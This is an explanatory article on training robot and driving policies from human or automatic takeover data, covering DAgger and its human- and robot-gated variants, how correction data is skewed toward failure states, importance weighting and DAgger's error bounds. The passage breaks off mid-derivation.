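# Training on correction data gathered near the edge of failure

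## What is correction data, and where does it come from?

Correction data is the record of what an overseer did after taking control from a learning system. For example, a safety driver might grab the wheel of a self-driving car that is heading for a kerb, or a technician might take over a robot arm that is losing its grip on a shirt. The machine logs its sensor readings and the overseer's actions for as long as the overseer stays in control, and engineers later train it to imitate those actions in similar situations. Overseers mostly step in when something is about to go wrong, so most of the recordings come from situations close to failure. This raises the question of how such training affects the machine's behaviour in ordinary situations, where no overseer would have stepped in. The question comes from robotics and driving, but developers of language models face a version of it when they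 train on hostile prompts and refusals.

A *policy* is the rule, now usually a neural network, that maps what a system observes to what it does. A lane-keeping car's policy, for example, maps a camera image to a steering angle. A *state* is the situation at one moment, such as the car's position, speed and heading. The *state distribution* describes how often each state occurs while a given policy is in control, or while a policy and an overseer share control. It depends on who is driving, since a half-trained network will drift onto the verge fairly often on a road where a careful human would nearly always stay mid-lane. *Ordinary states* are the ones a deployed policy meets most of the time, in which no overseer would step in.

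### Behaviour cloning and the drifting car

The simplest way to get a policy from an expert is *behaviour cloning*. The expert does the task, a computer records pairs of states and actions, and a supervised learning algorithm fits the policy to those pairs. For an action that varies continuously, such as a steering angle, the usual training loss is the squared distance between the policy's action and the expert's, as Santana explains in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025). Writing $\pi^*$ for the expert and $d_{\pi^*}$ for the expert's state distribution, behaviour cloning looks for

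$$\hat{\pi} = \arg\min_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_{\pi^*}}[\ell(s,\pi)],$$

where $\ell(s,\pi)$ measures how far the policy's action in state $s$ lies from the expert's. What the engineer really wants is a small loss under $d_{\pi}$, the distribution of states that the policy itself will produce. The two distributions are sure to agree only if the policy copies the expert perfectly.

Suppose a network learns to steer a car from recordings of a good driver. Nearly every image shows the road from the middle of the lane. The network copies the driver well but not exactly, and a small steering error puts the car half a metre to the right. The view from there is slightly unfamiliar, so the next steering command is slightly worse, and the car moves further out. No recording shows how to steer back from that position, because the good driver was never in it. This is an example of *covariate shift*,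 a difference between the inputs a model was trained on and those it receives in use, caused here by the network's own errors.

Engineers at the chip maker NVIDIA ran into this problem with DAVE-2, a network that steered a real car from camera images (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016, *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*). They had about 72 hours of human driving, but judged that training on it alone would let the car drift slowly off the road. To create the missing states, they used cameras to the left and right of the central one, plus some image warping, to produce views from shifted and rotated positions. They labelled each view with the steering that would bring the car back within two seconds. Larger, more recent networks can still have this problem. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) shows a current driving model, trained by behaviour cloning and started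 near the road edge, that steers too little and leaves the road. The same model recovers after self-play, in which it practises in traffic made up of copies of itself. This is a single illustrated case rather than a failure rate, but the paper gives the same explanation, that expert logs rarely contain such states.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the standard worst case for how a policy's errors compound. Suppose the policy errs with probability $\epsilon$ at each step in the expert's states, and the task lasts $T$ steps. If an error had no effect on later states, the expected number of errors would be $T\epsilon$. But one early error can take the policy to states the expert never visited, where it may err at every remaining step, so the expected total can grow as $T^2\epsilon$. With 600 steps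 and an error rate of one in ten thousand, the two formulas give 0.06 and 36 errors. In most real tasks, errors probably compound less than this.

More demonstrations of the same sort do not help much. Ross and colleagues trained a simple controller to steer in Super Tux Kart, a racing game, on a floating track that the kart can fall off. Extra laps by the human expert did not reduce the falls, because the laps were nearly all alike and taught the controller little about recovering from its own mistakes. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well ahead of an obstacle. The player trained to copy it often ran right up against an obstacle and stayed there, because it had no examples of how to get free.

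### DAgger

The remedy that Ross and colleagues proposed is Dataset Aggregation, or *DAgger*. It collects the expert's advice in the states that the learner reaches:

1. The expert performs the task, and engineers train a first policy on the recordings by behaviour cloning.
2. They let the policy run and record every state it reaches, including those it reaches by mistake.
3. For each recorded state, the expert gives the action that he or she would have taken there.
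4. The engineers add these new pairs to all the earlier ones.
5. They train a new policy on the whole collection and return to step 2. After a fixed number of rounds they keep the policy that does best in a validation test.

The general version lets the expert take some of the actions in step 2. In round $i$, the system executes the expert's action with probability $\beta_i$ and the learner's otherwise. This is written $\pi_i = \beta_i \pi^* + (1-\beta_i)\hat{\pi}_i$, which, as Santana points out, describes a random choice at every time step, not an average of the two actions. $\beta_i$ starts at 1 and falls towards 0 over the rounds. The dataset always records the expert's action, even when the system executes the learner's.

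Ross and colleagues collected one lap of new data per round, about 1,000 images, and after 15 rounds their kart never fell off the track. They also proved that, under certain assumptions, errors under DAgger grow in proportion to $T$ instead of $T^2$. In the Mario game, they got a slightly better player by leaving the planner some control in the early rounds. It covered an average distance of 3,030 per stage, compared with 2,980. They tentatively attribute this to the many examples of Mario stuck in one place that the early data otherwise contained, which suggests that failures can make up a large part of a DAgger dataset, at least for a while.

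Still, DAgger does not select for failures, because the expert labels the whole run. Once the learner can more or less drive, a lap with one wobble yields a few labels for the wobble and hundreds for ordinary driving, roughly in proportion to how often each occurs. The data becomes skewed towards failure when people stop labelling everything.

### Handing the gate to a human

Labelling every state a robot visits is too much work for a person. *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot arm doing a 30-second task with 20 control steps a second. Each run has 600 states, and someone would have to estimate the right movement in every one. A planning program can do that, but a person working from recorded frames of an arm that moves in six dimensions will tire and will often be wrong.

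Labelling during the run has its own problem, which *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) describes for driving. People steer by turning the wheel, seeing what the car does and adjusting. If the learner has full control, the expert's steering has no effect on the car, so the expert has nothing to adjust to. If control switches between the two at random, the car responds to the expert's steering late or only some of the time, and people overcorrect, much as pilots can make an aircraft oscillate by overcorrecting when it responds slowly. The labels then record how people steer with a faulty wheel. Letting an incompletely trained policy drive is also dangerous.

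Kelly and colleagues' answer was to give the human expert full control for an uninterrupted stretch, an *intervention*, and to let the expert decide when it begins and ends. The learner drives until the expert judges that the car has entered an unsafe region. The expert takes over, steers back to safety and returns control. In their test car, turning the steering wheel took control and pressing a button gave it back. The name HG-DAgger stands for human-gated DAgger, a *gate* being whatever rule decides when control passes to the overseer. Formally, let $\mathcal{P}$ be the permitted set, meaning the states that the expert considers safe. The gate is

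$$g(x_t) = \mathbb{1}[x_t \notin \mathcal{P}],$$

which equals 1 when the expert judges the state $x_t$ to lie outside the permitted set, and 0 otherwise. During round $i$ the car follows

$$\pi_i(x_t) = \begin{cases} \pi_H(x_t) & \text{if } g(x_t)=1, \\ \pi_{N_i}(o_t) & \text{if } g(x_t)=0, \end{cases}$$

with $\pi_H$ for the human and $\pi_{N_i}$ for the current learner, or novice. The novice receives only an observation $o_t$, since a person in the car has access to more than the network does. The new data from the round is

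$$\mathcal{D}_i = \{(o_t, a_t) : x_t \in \xi_i \text{ and } g(x_t)=1\},$$

where $a_t = \pi_H(x_t)$ is the expert's action and $\xi_i$ stands for all the driving done in that round. The condition $g(x_t)=1$ is the one that matters. Where DAgger keeps every state of the run with an expert label, HG-DAgger keeps only those in which the expert was in control and throws the rest away.

$\mathcal{P}$ exists in the expert's judgement and nobody measures it. A nervous expert has a smaller $\mathcal{P}$ than a relaxed one. Kelly and colleagues accept that the method does not suit tasks where a person cannot spot danger and react quickly. The notation also doesn't show that an expert who has taken over keeps control until the car is stable again. A typical intervention therefore starts with the car in trouble and ends with something close to normal driving.

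The human gate requires someone to watch all the time. In *ThriftyDAgger*, Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) contrast human gating with "robot-gated" methods, in which the machine signals for help when a computed value, such as an estimated risk of failure, crosses a threshold.

Human gating is now routine. *DeMaVLA* (Su, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same gate and the same rule about what to keep to a laundry-folding robot whose network has 6.6 billion parameters. Cars on public roads produce correction data in bulk. *Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses 11,162 takeovers from production vehicles in three Chinese cities, each saved with the 30 seconds before and after it. These takeovers are failures only in a loose sense. About 36% of the raw takeovers concerned navigation, such as not following the route into a right turn, 34% concerned lane changes,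 and 22% concerned avoiding obstacles. Ren and colleagues add that drivers sometimes take over too late, and sometimes when the car's plan was good.

### Corrections alone, or corrections added to demonstrations

HG-DAgger trains a policy on ordinary demonstrations as well as on data gathered near failure. The training set starts with a batch of demonstrations, $\mathcal{D}_{BC}$, and each $\mathcal{D}_i$ is added to it. In the driving experiments, where the car had to weave between stationary vehicles on a two-lane road, Kelly and colleagues began with 10,000 expert labels from demonstrations and added 2,000 in each of five rounds (fewer in the last, because by then the novice seldom needed help). Corrections therefore always made up less than half of the data on which HG-DAgger beat both DAgger and behaviour cloning. Kelly and colleagues expect the corrections to teach the novice to return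 to the demonstrated paths, which assumes it has already learned them. Su and colleagues' folding robot started from an even larger base, with about 5,000 hours of demonstrations before any corrections.

Training a policy on corrections alone can make it worse. In *Compliant Residual DAgger*, Xu, Hou and colleagues (2025) started with robot policies trained on 150 demonstrations per task. One stood books upright on a shelf in 40% of attempts, and the other fitted a belt over two pulleys in 20%. They then gathered 50 correction episodes per task with each of several collection methods. Fine-tuning the existing policies on the corrections alone lowered success by 30 percentage points on the books and 15 on the belt, averaged over the collection methods. The robots made unstable, noisy movements and soon reached states that neither dataset covered. Retraining from scratch on demonstrations and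 corrections together kept the movements stable but barely changed the success rates (about 2 points down on the books, 5 up on the belt), because the demonstrations outweighed the few corrections. These figures are rough, since each combination had only 20 trials, but a fall from 40% to about 10% is hard to attribute to chance.

Labels in the literature can blur the distinction. *Pixel-UMI* (2026), which tests two-armed robots on folding boxes and hanging up jackets, has a training condition called "interventions only", but the policy in that condition also trains on human demonstrations. The condition excludes the parts of the corrected runs in which the policy itself was in control.

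Even when the training data includes demonstrations, someone has to decide how to use the overseer's time. *Learning to Fold* (2026) describes a prizewinning garment-folding robot whose demonstrations showed only clean, successful folds. To supply recoveries, the developer took over whenever the robot began to fail, and concentrated on the hardest starting positions. The developer now suspects that polishing clean folds from easy positions would have scored higher. This is one person's hunch about one competition, but it points to a limitation of corrections. They show how to get out of trouble but contain very little about the states in which nothing went wrong, where a working policy spends most of its time. Xu and colleagues warn that a network trained only on corrections "can extrapolate badly around states where no correction is provided".

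## In what ways is the data skewed?

Because Kelly and colleagues keep only the states in which the expert has control, one can work out how often each state turns up in the correction data. Let $d_i(s)$ be the visiting density, that is, the state distribution of the policy and the overseer together in round $i$. Let $g_i(s)$ be the gate, now a probability between 0 and 1, since an overseer may take over in some state on one run and let it pass on the next. The density of the correction data is proportional to the product of the two:

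$$p_i(s) = \frac{d_i(s)\,g_i(s)}{Z_i}, \qquad Z_i = \int d_i(s')\,g_i(s')\,ds'.$$

$Z_i$ is the share of time the overseer is in control. The ratio $p_i(s)/d_i(s) = g_i(s)/Z_i$ is how many times more common a state is in the correction data than in the system's experience.

Suppose a robot runs 100 episodes of 30 seconds at 20 control steps a second, for a total of 60,000 states. In 20 of the episodes, the overseer steps in once for three seconds, which yields 1,200 states in all. A corrections-only dataset consists of those states, which are 2% of the robot's experience. With $Z_i = 0.02$, a state in which the overseer always has control is 50 times as common in that dataset as in the robot's experience, and a state in which the overseer never has control is absent.

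Interventions also affect $d_i$ itself. If a person rescues a robot during the first part of a job, the robot may start the second part from a position that the policy would seldom have reached alone. In *RaC* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a method for long two-armed tasks such as putting a shirt on a hanger, the operator ends the episode as soon as the intervention is over to keep such states out of the data.

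### What is missing and what piles up

In the example, the corrections leave out 58,800 states, nearly all of them ordinary. They include a few ordinary states from the end of interventions. Ordinary demonstrations, by contrast, contain few recoveries. Hu and colleagues found recoveries in only 3.68% of episodes in DROID, a large collection of robot demonstrations.

The mix of actions shifts along with the mix of states. If the overseer brakes hard in 300 of the 1,200 correction states and nobody brakes hard anywhere else, hard braking makes up 25% of the corrections but only 0.5% of the experience.

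The overseer's habits affect which actions are overrepresented. Hu and colleagues distinguish *correction* segments, which carry the current step of the task forward, from *recovery* segments, which bring the robot back to a familiar earlier position. Operators using HG-DAgger mostly push the task forward from the robot's current position. In RaC, Hu and colleagues' method, operators have to go back first and then finish the step. Policies trained this way learned to retry, and did better than policies trained on HG-DAgger-style corrections at hanging shirts, sealing a lid and packing a takeaway box. But RaC deliberately collects many recovery segments, and going back undoes progress, so it is useful only when something has gone wrong.

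HG-DAgger's dataset also does not record the overseer's approval of the policy's behaviour. In the example, someone watched the robot for 58,800 states and chose not to step in, which is a kind of judgement that its behaviour was good enough. Some later methods do learn from the absence of intervention, although it does not always mean approval.

### Late takeovers

People often step in late. In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026), human experts supervised simulated cars. Sometimes the expert saw the car slowly making a mistake and waited to see whether it would recover. Sometimes the expert didn't react in time, or took over when a crash was already unavoidable. *Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2023) puts its own operator's average reaction time at two seconds, or about 15 robot actions. At the example's 20 steps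 a second, that delay covers 40 states per intervention, or 800 in total. The policy was already going wrong in those states, but none of them are in the correction data.

Zhu and colleagues give the example of a robot that veers off its path towards a tree. If the expert takes over just before the collision, the recording shows how to avoid a tree directly ahead, but not how to avoid the original mistake of leaving the path. The next policy may then veer off in the same way and need rescuing again.

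They model the delay with a gate that adds up recent errors:

$$g_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \sum_{k=t-w}^{t} c(s_k,a_k) > \alpha, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $c(s_k,a_k)$ is the expert's private estimate of how bad an action was, $w$ is how far back the expert looks, and $\alpha$ is the expert's tolerance. A distracted expert has a higher $\alpha$ than an attentive one and reacts only to a large error or a long series of small ones. Since the sum depends on earlier steps, the same state can lead to a takeover on one run and not on another.

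Zhu and colleagues found that long delays before a takeover led to worse policies than short ones on a simulated humanoid, despite any variety that late takeovers might add to the data. People can't control such a body, so a trained policy acted as the expert and a formula decided when it took over. They ran HG-DAgger on three datasets of equal size. The resulting policies earned an average reward of 4,165 with short delays, 3,714 with average delays and 3,343 with long ones. The standard deviations are between about 190 and 330, so the gap between short and long delays is clear, but the gap between average and long delays is less certain.

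Saving the moments before a takeover records the cause of the failure. Ren and colleagues, for example, save the 30 seconds before each takeover in their production cars. The recording still doesn't show what the driver should have done during that time, and methods for working that out need extra assumptions.

### How the skew changes between rounds

Both $d_i$ and $g_i$ change from round to round. As the policy improves, it gets into trouble less often, so $Z_i$ falls and the corrections become fewer and more selective. If only 5 of the 100 episodes need an intervention, the corrections shrink to 300 states, and a state in which the overseer always has control becomes 200 times as common in that round's corrections as in its experience.

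Engineers usually train on all rounds together. If every round has the same amount of experience, the combined density is

$$p_{1:n}(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{Z_i}{\sum_j Z_j}\, p_i(s),$$

so each round counts in proportion to how much help the policy needed in it. With 20, then 10, then 5 interventions, the first round supplies 1,200 of 2,100 correction states, or 57%. Many of these will show how to recover from mistakes that the current policy no longer makes.

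The overseer's tolerance for mistakes can also change over time. Zhu and colleagues expect it to grow as experts come to trust the policy, and they imitate this in their experiments by raising the target for $\alpha$ from round to round. Takeovers then come later, and small mistakes drop out of the data even if the policy still makes them. A falling intervention rate is therefore hard to interpret without a separate test of the policy, because the overseer may have become more tolerant. Liu and colleagues ran such a test on all four of their tasks, and found that the policy's success rate without help rose over successive rounds as the share of intervention samples fell. They used a single operator per task, and say that this person's skill and tolerance for risk may have biased the results.

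### Automatic gates

Changes in trust don't affect an automatic gate, but the gate still skews the data in a way that depends on the quantity it measures.

The data can be skewed toward states where the learner is likely to disagree with the expert. *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zhang and Cho, 2016) describes SafeDAgger, which uses a second network to predict whether the driving network's steering will differ from the expert's by more than a threshold. Zhang and Cho set the threshold so that about 22% of the initial examples counted as unsafe. Judging by sample images, these were mostly frames with other cars or sharp curves. The expert drives and labels only in the flagged states, so empty straight roads mostly drop out of the new data.

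Zhang and Cho compared this selection with DAgger in a racing simulator. Both methods added the same number of new examples, but DAgger drew its examples at random from a much larger pool. After three rounds, the SafeDAgger network drove perfectly on the test tracks, and it had improved much faster than the DAgger network. Both networks had started from the same recordings of ordinary driving, so adding skewed data to an ordinary base can work better than adding unskewed data.

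**Uncertainty.** A fixed limit on disagreement between learner and expert doesn't account for how much an error matters. A steering error that is harmless on an open road can be fatal beside a wall. *EnsembleDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018) therefore trains several networks on the same task and uses the variance of their outputs as a measure of uncertainty. The learner acts only if its average action is close to the expert's and the variance is low. The reasoning is that experts keep away from danger, so a state that is unfamiliar to the networks is probably closer to danger. The expert labels every state, whoever is driving, so the gate changes $d_i$ but not the choice of what to label. By steering away from unfamiliar states, the expert makes them rarer in the data than they would be if the learner drove alone.

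**Novelty and risk.** ThriftyDAgger uses the same kind of variance to measure novelty and adds a measure of risk. Hoque and colleagues train a network to estimate the probability, discounted for delay, that the robot will reach its goal, and define risk as one minus this estimate. The risk measure picks up familiar but delicate moments, such as threading a ring over a peg. A takeover begins when either value passes its threshold. The user sets the thresholds indirectly by choosing a budget. With a budget of 1%, the thresholds sit at the top 1% of values from the states the robot has visited so far. Some states will always fall in that top 1%, even if the policy could handle them.

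**Diffusion loss.** Disagreement between networks is misleading when a task has two good solutions. If an object can go round an obstacle clockwise or anticlockwise, some networks will output one route and some the other, so the variance will be high although each route is sound. *Diff-DAgger* (Lee, Kang and Kuo, 2024) instead uses a diffusion policy, which produces an action by removing noise from a random starting point step by step. The gate computes the policy's training loss on its own proposed action. It hands control to the expert when the loss stays above a high quantile of the losses on the training data, usually the 99th percentile, for one or two steps in a row. The expert then finishes the task.

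The choice of gate also affects how late the expert takes over. In one set of runs illustrated by Lee and colleagues, a robot had to plug in a charger. Diff-DAgger called the expert after 9.1 seconds, when the charger slipped. ThriftyDAgger called the expert after 14.7 seconds, when the robot had already dropped the charger. EnsembleDAgger never called the expert, and the run timed out after 25 seconds.

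### Reward-DAgger

The gates above depend on the policy, the task or both, so engineers may have to recalibrate them whenever either changes. Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık (2026), in *Reward-DAgger*, avoid this by measuring progress on the task. They use Robometer-4B, a general-purpose model that takes the camera images and a written instruction, and estimates at each moment how much of the task is complete, from 0 to 1. The gate fires in either of two cases:

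- **Progress drops.** Over the last 75 steps, the rank correlation between time and progress is below −0.9, and progress is at least 0.05 below its highest point in that window. This would happen if the robot dropped an object.
- **Progress stalls.** Over the last 225 steps, the rank correlation is below 0. This would happen if the robot kept missing its grasp.

Li and colleagues first measured how well different gates detect failure on four simulated tasks, with 150 test runs each. They scored the gates by balanced accuracy, the average of how often a gate fires in failed runs and how often it doesn't fire in successful ones. At its best setting for each task, Reward-DAgger reached at least 0.96 on all four, the highest of the six methods.

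They then used one fixed setting on eight tasks, four of them with a real robot arm. On the real arm, each method had two rounds of training, with 1,500 steps of human control per round. The table gives success rates without human help over 20 test runs.

| Task | Before | Reward-DAgger | ThriftyDAgger | Diff-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack one block on another | 65% | 80% | 55% | 70% |
| Put a marker in a cup | 20% | 40% | 25% | 40% |
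| Move bread from toaster to bowl | 35% | 45% | 50% | 30% |
| Take two objects out of a basket | 75% | 90% | 80% | 80% |

A single run changes a task's success rate by five percentage points, so the result for any one task is weak evidence. Across all four tasks, success rose from 39 of 80 runs to 51 with Reward-DAgger, 44 with Diff-DAgger and 42 with ThriftyDAgger.

Li and colleagues also report that ThriftyDAgger and Diff-DAgger often fired during runs that were going well, especially in the early rounds, while Reward-DAgger rarely did. Lee and colleagues had earlier found the same for ThriftyDAgger. They trained policies that succeeded about half the time and checked when each gate fired. On one task, pushing a T-shaped block into position, ThriftyDAgger fired in 98% of successful runs and Diff-DAgger in 8%. Diff-DAgger's rate rose to 48% when the training data came from two experts who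 turned the block in opposite directions, so its false alarms seem to vary a lot with the task and the data.

Reward-DAgger is slow to detect a stall. Its long window covers more than 11 seconds in the simulated tasks, and Li and colleagues say that repeated failed grasps may go on for several seconds before the gate fires. Because it responds after a failure has begun, its corrections have the same gap as those of a human overseer who intervenes late.

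### Do needless takeovers reduce the skew?

False alarms bring some ordinary states back into the corrections but miss others, because they cluster where a state is unusual or where the task has several solutions. If a gate fired completely at random, $g_i(s)$ would be the same constant everywhere and would cancel out of the formula, so $p_i$ would equal $d_i$. The corrections would then contain ordinary states in their true proportions.

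Suppose that in the example the gate also fires in 40 of the 80 episodes that needed no help, again for three seconds each. This adds 2,400 ordinary states to the 1,200 corrections, so ordinary states make up about two thirds of the data. The overseer's time in control rises from one minute to three, and the number of interruptions from 20 to 60. In Diff-DAgger and in Li and colleagues' experiments, the expert keeps control until the episode ends. Under that rule, the 40 false alarms would add 12,000 states and ten minutes of work if they came halfway through on average. Lee and colleagues worry more about missed failures than about false alarms, which they consider fairly harmless because a false alarm merely turns the run into something like an ordinary demonstration.

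In *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) gave several methods 2,000 steps each of expert involvement in a driving simulator, where a trained network acted as the expert. On a simple test road, ThriftyDAgger often called for takeovers on clear straight stretches, while their own gate, which learns to predict disagreement with the expert, called for them only near traffic cones and a roadblock. In the full simulator, their policy completed 82% of test drives, compared with 58% for ThriftyDAgger's and 33% for one trained on plain demonstrations of the same length. Ordinary states were apparently less useful per step than difficult ones, at least for the overall success rate, which doesn't separate ordinary driving from emergencies.

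Hoque and colleagues' results point the other way. On a simulated ring-and-peg task, ThriftyDAgger's policy succeeded in 73 of 100 runs and HG-DAgger's in 57. ThriftyDAgger hands control back only when the robot agrees with the human and the estimated risk is low, so its interventions run long. In successful training episodes, the human took about 44 actions per episode with ThriftyDAgger (roughly 42% of all actions) and 20 with HG-DAgger (17%). The longer interventions probably included more ordinary states, but the policy also had more human data of every kind, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of a milder skew.

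Hoque and colleagues measure the burden on the human as

$$B = C\,(L + I),$$

where $C$ is the number of takeovers per episode, $L$ is the time lost in switching to the robot and back, and $I$ is the number of human actions per takeover. ThriftyDAgger had about 0.9 takeovers per episode and HG-DAgger 1.5. On these averages, ThriftyDAgger costs less only if each switch wastes more than about 38 steps. The formula leaves out the time spent watching, which is most of the work when a person controls the gate.

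Interruptions are a drawback in themselves. In a user study, ten people each supervised three simulated robots while playing a card-matching game. With SafeDAgger, which interrupted them an average of 22 times per session, they found 18 pairs of cards and the robots completed 3 tasks. With ThriftyDAgger, which interrupted them an average of 8 times, they found 33 pairs and the robots completed 9 tasks. An engineer who wants more ordinary states can record extra demonstrations or give the existing ones more weight in training, neither of which interrupts anyone.

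## When is data from near failure enough to learn the whole task?

A policy can sometimes learn a whole task from states near failure, if it generalises correctly from them to the rest. A steering problem with one variable is small enough to show when this works. Let $x$ be a car's distance from the middle of its lane, positive to the right, with the edges of the lane at $x = \pm 1$. Suppose the right steering is

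$$a^*(x) = -x^3,$$

where negative values steer left. At the right-hand edge the car should steer left with a strength of 1, and at $x = 0.3$ with a strength of only 0.027. The overseer steps in only at the edges, so the training data consists of two points: steer $-1$ at $x = 1$, and steer $1$ at $x = -1$.

A linear learner, $a = -wx$, fits both points with zero training error when $w = 1$, so an engineer looking only at the corrections would see no problem. But at $x = 0.3$ it steers with a strength of 0.3, about 11 times too hard.

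A more flexible learner also has a cubic term, $a = -(w_1 x + w_3 x^3)$. It can represent the right answer, with $w_1 = 0$ and $w_3 = 1$, but any pair of weights that add up to 1 fits the data equally well. With $w_1 = 2$ and $w_3 = -1$, the car steers 21 times as hard as it should at $x = 0.3$. With $w_1 = -1$ and $w_3 = 2$, it steers away from the middle of the lane there. The training procedure determines which pair the learner ends up with. Gradient descent from zero ends at the pair with the smallest sum of squares, $w_1 = w_3 = 0.5$, which makes the car steer about 6 times as hard as it should at $x = 0.3$.

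Now add two ordinary points, at $x = \pm 0.3$, with the right steering for each. Only $w_1 = 0$ and $w_3 = 1$ fits all four points, so the flexible learner gets the steering exactly right everywhere, including at offsets that it never saw. The linear learner hardly improves. With equal numbers of edge points and ordinary points, its best slope is

$$w = \frac{1 + 0.3 \times 0.027}{1 + 0.3^2} \approx 0.925,$$

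which is still about 10 times too steep at $x = 0.3$. It has to compromise, and the edge points dominate because errors there are larger. Trained on the ordinary points alone, it would have the opposite fault, with a slope of 0.09 and steering 11 times too weak at the edge.

The order of training matters too. Suppose the flexible learner trains first on the ordinary points, until it steers perfectly at $x = 0.3$, and then on the edge points alone. Gradient descent moves both weights by the same amount until the edge points fit, and the learner ends up steering about 6.5 times too hard at $x = 0.3$. Xu and colleagues saw a similar problem when they fine-tuned robot policies on corrections alone.

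Wrong labels at the edge can also worsen steering near the middle. Suppose a frightened overseer steers with a strength of 1.5 at the edges, where 1 would be right. Trained on all four points, the flexible learner ends up with $w_1 \approx -0.05$ and $w_3 \approx 1.55$. It now steers slightly away from the middle whenever it is within about 0.18 of it, even though both ordinary labels were correct.

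The flexible learner needs enough capacity to represent the right policy, some coverage of ordinary states, and correct labels. A learner whose form is already right can do without the ordinary states. For example, one with only a cubic term would learn the whole task from a single point at the edge. Large neural networks have plenty of capacity, but their form is not fixed in this way, so they are closer to the flexible learner and have far more than two weights to determine.

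### Giving some examples more weight

If ordinary states are scarce in the data, an obvious remedy is to make each of them count for more. *Importance weighting* multiplies the loss on each training example by

$$w(s) = \frac{p_{\text{test}}(s)}{p_{\text{train}}(s)},$$

the ratio between how common the state is in use and how common it is in the training data. The average weighted loss on the training data then equals, in expectation, the average loss in use.

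Suppose the car spends 98% of its time at $x = \pm 0.3$ and 2% at the edges, while the training data is split equally. Reweighting the data to match gives the ordinary points a weight of 1.96 and the edge points a weight of 0.04. The linear learner's slope then falls from 0.925 to about 0.26. It steers about 3 times as hard as it should at $x = 0.3$, down from 10 times, but only a quarter as hard as it should at the edge. That could be worse overall, since a mistake at the edge may put the car off the road. The flexible learner doesn't change, because it already fits every point.

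Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, proved the general version. The density ratio gives the best weights once there is enough data if the model can't represent the truth, while equal weights are best if it can. With moderate amounts of data, the best weights lie between the two.

Neural networks often behave like the flexible learner. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained image and text classifiers with weight ratios from 256:1 to 1:256. The weights had a clear effect early in training, but after enough passes through the data, most weighted networks were indistinguishable from unweighted ones. Penalising large network weights restored some of the effect, while dropout, another common way to prevent overfitting, did not. *Understand the Effect of Importance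 Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeats some of these experiments and reaches the same conclusion. Policies trained on human actions may respond more to weighting, since people act inconsistently and a network that stops training early won't fit every action. Still, an engineer who changes the weights should check whether the policy has changed too.

Importance weighting can't replace states that are missing altogether. In the notation used earlier, the density of the correction data is $d_i(s)\,g_i(s)/Z_i$. To recover the system's whole experience $d_i$, the weight has to be

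$$w(s) = \frac{Z_i}{g_i(s)}.$$

If the overseer takes over on one visit in a thousand to some state, each correction from that state gets a thousand times the weight of one from a state where the overseer always takes over. A few unusual examples can then determine the fit. If the overseer never takes over in that state, $g_i(s)$ is zero and there are no examples to weight.

Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems*, proved that when the training data misses a region the test data covers, the weighted loss is always lower than the true loss, because it leaves out the loss from that region. They also built a toy example with red and blue points in a two-by-two grid of squares. The training data came only from the two squares on the left, and the test data from all four. Importance weighting worked well with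 one arrangement of the colours and failed completely with another. The training data had no points on the right, so success depended on whether the boundary learned on the left happened to extend correctly.

Their remedy needs a small sample from the conditions of use, detects which of those examples lie outside the training data, and adds them to the training set. In the toy example, adding four such points, one per square, was enough to fix the failure, although training on those four alone worked poorly. For a robot, this would mean recording some ordinary states. The coverage conditions for offline reinforcement learning are stricter in some ways because they involve actions as well as states.

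### What DAgger guarantees, and what gating removes

DAgger comes with a proof that the final policy does well in its own states. Suppose it runs for $N$ rounds, and write $L_i(\pi)$ for the average loss of a policy $\pi$ on the states visited in round $i$. Then

$$\epsilon_N = \min_{\pi} \frac{L_1(\pi) + \dots + L_N(\pi)}{N}$$

is the loss of the best single policy, averaged over all the rounds. This number reflects the capacity of the learner, since it is small only if one policy can match the expert in all those states. Ross and colleagues proved that if $N$ grows slightly faster than the task length $T$, at least one of the policies trained along the way, $\hat{\pi}$, satisfies

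$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_{\hat{\pi}}}[\ell(s,\hat{\pi})] \le \epsilon_N + O(1/T).$$

The left-hand side is the loss in the states that the policy itself produces, which behaviour cloning leaves uncontrolled. A second result turns this into a bound on the total cost $J$ over the task:

$$J(\hat{\pi}) \le J(\pi^*) + u\,T\,\epsilon_N + O(1).$$

Here $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the remaining cost if the expert acts from then on. The number of rounds needed for this second result also grows with $u$.

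The proof assumes that the loss is bounded and strongly convex, meaning roughly that it is bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. That holds for simple regularised models but not for the weights of a deep network. It also assumes that the expert's share of control, $\beta_i$, shrinks at least geometrically, and that each round provides unlimited data. With limited data, a similar bound holds with high probability, but it takes more rounds. The argument itself has three steps:

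1. Retraining on all the data so far is a "no-regret" procedure. Over many rounds, the average loss of each policy on the states of its own round comes close to $\epsilon_N$.
2. As the expert's share of control falls to zero, the states in each round become the ones that the policy would produce alone.
3. If the average loss over the rounds is close to $\epsilon_N$, at least one of the policies does no worse than that average.

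Step 1 needs the expert's label for every state in the round. With a gate, labels exist only where the overseer has control, so the retraining reduces the loss under $p_i$, the density of the correction data. The loss over the whole round splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{d_i}[\ell] = Z_i\,\mathbb{E}_{p_i}[\ell] + (1-Z_i)\,\mathbb{E}_{q_i}[\ell],$$

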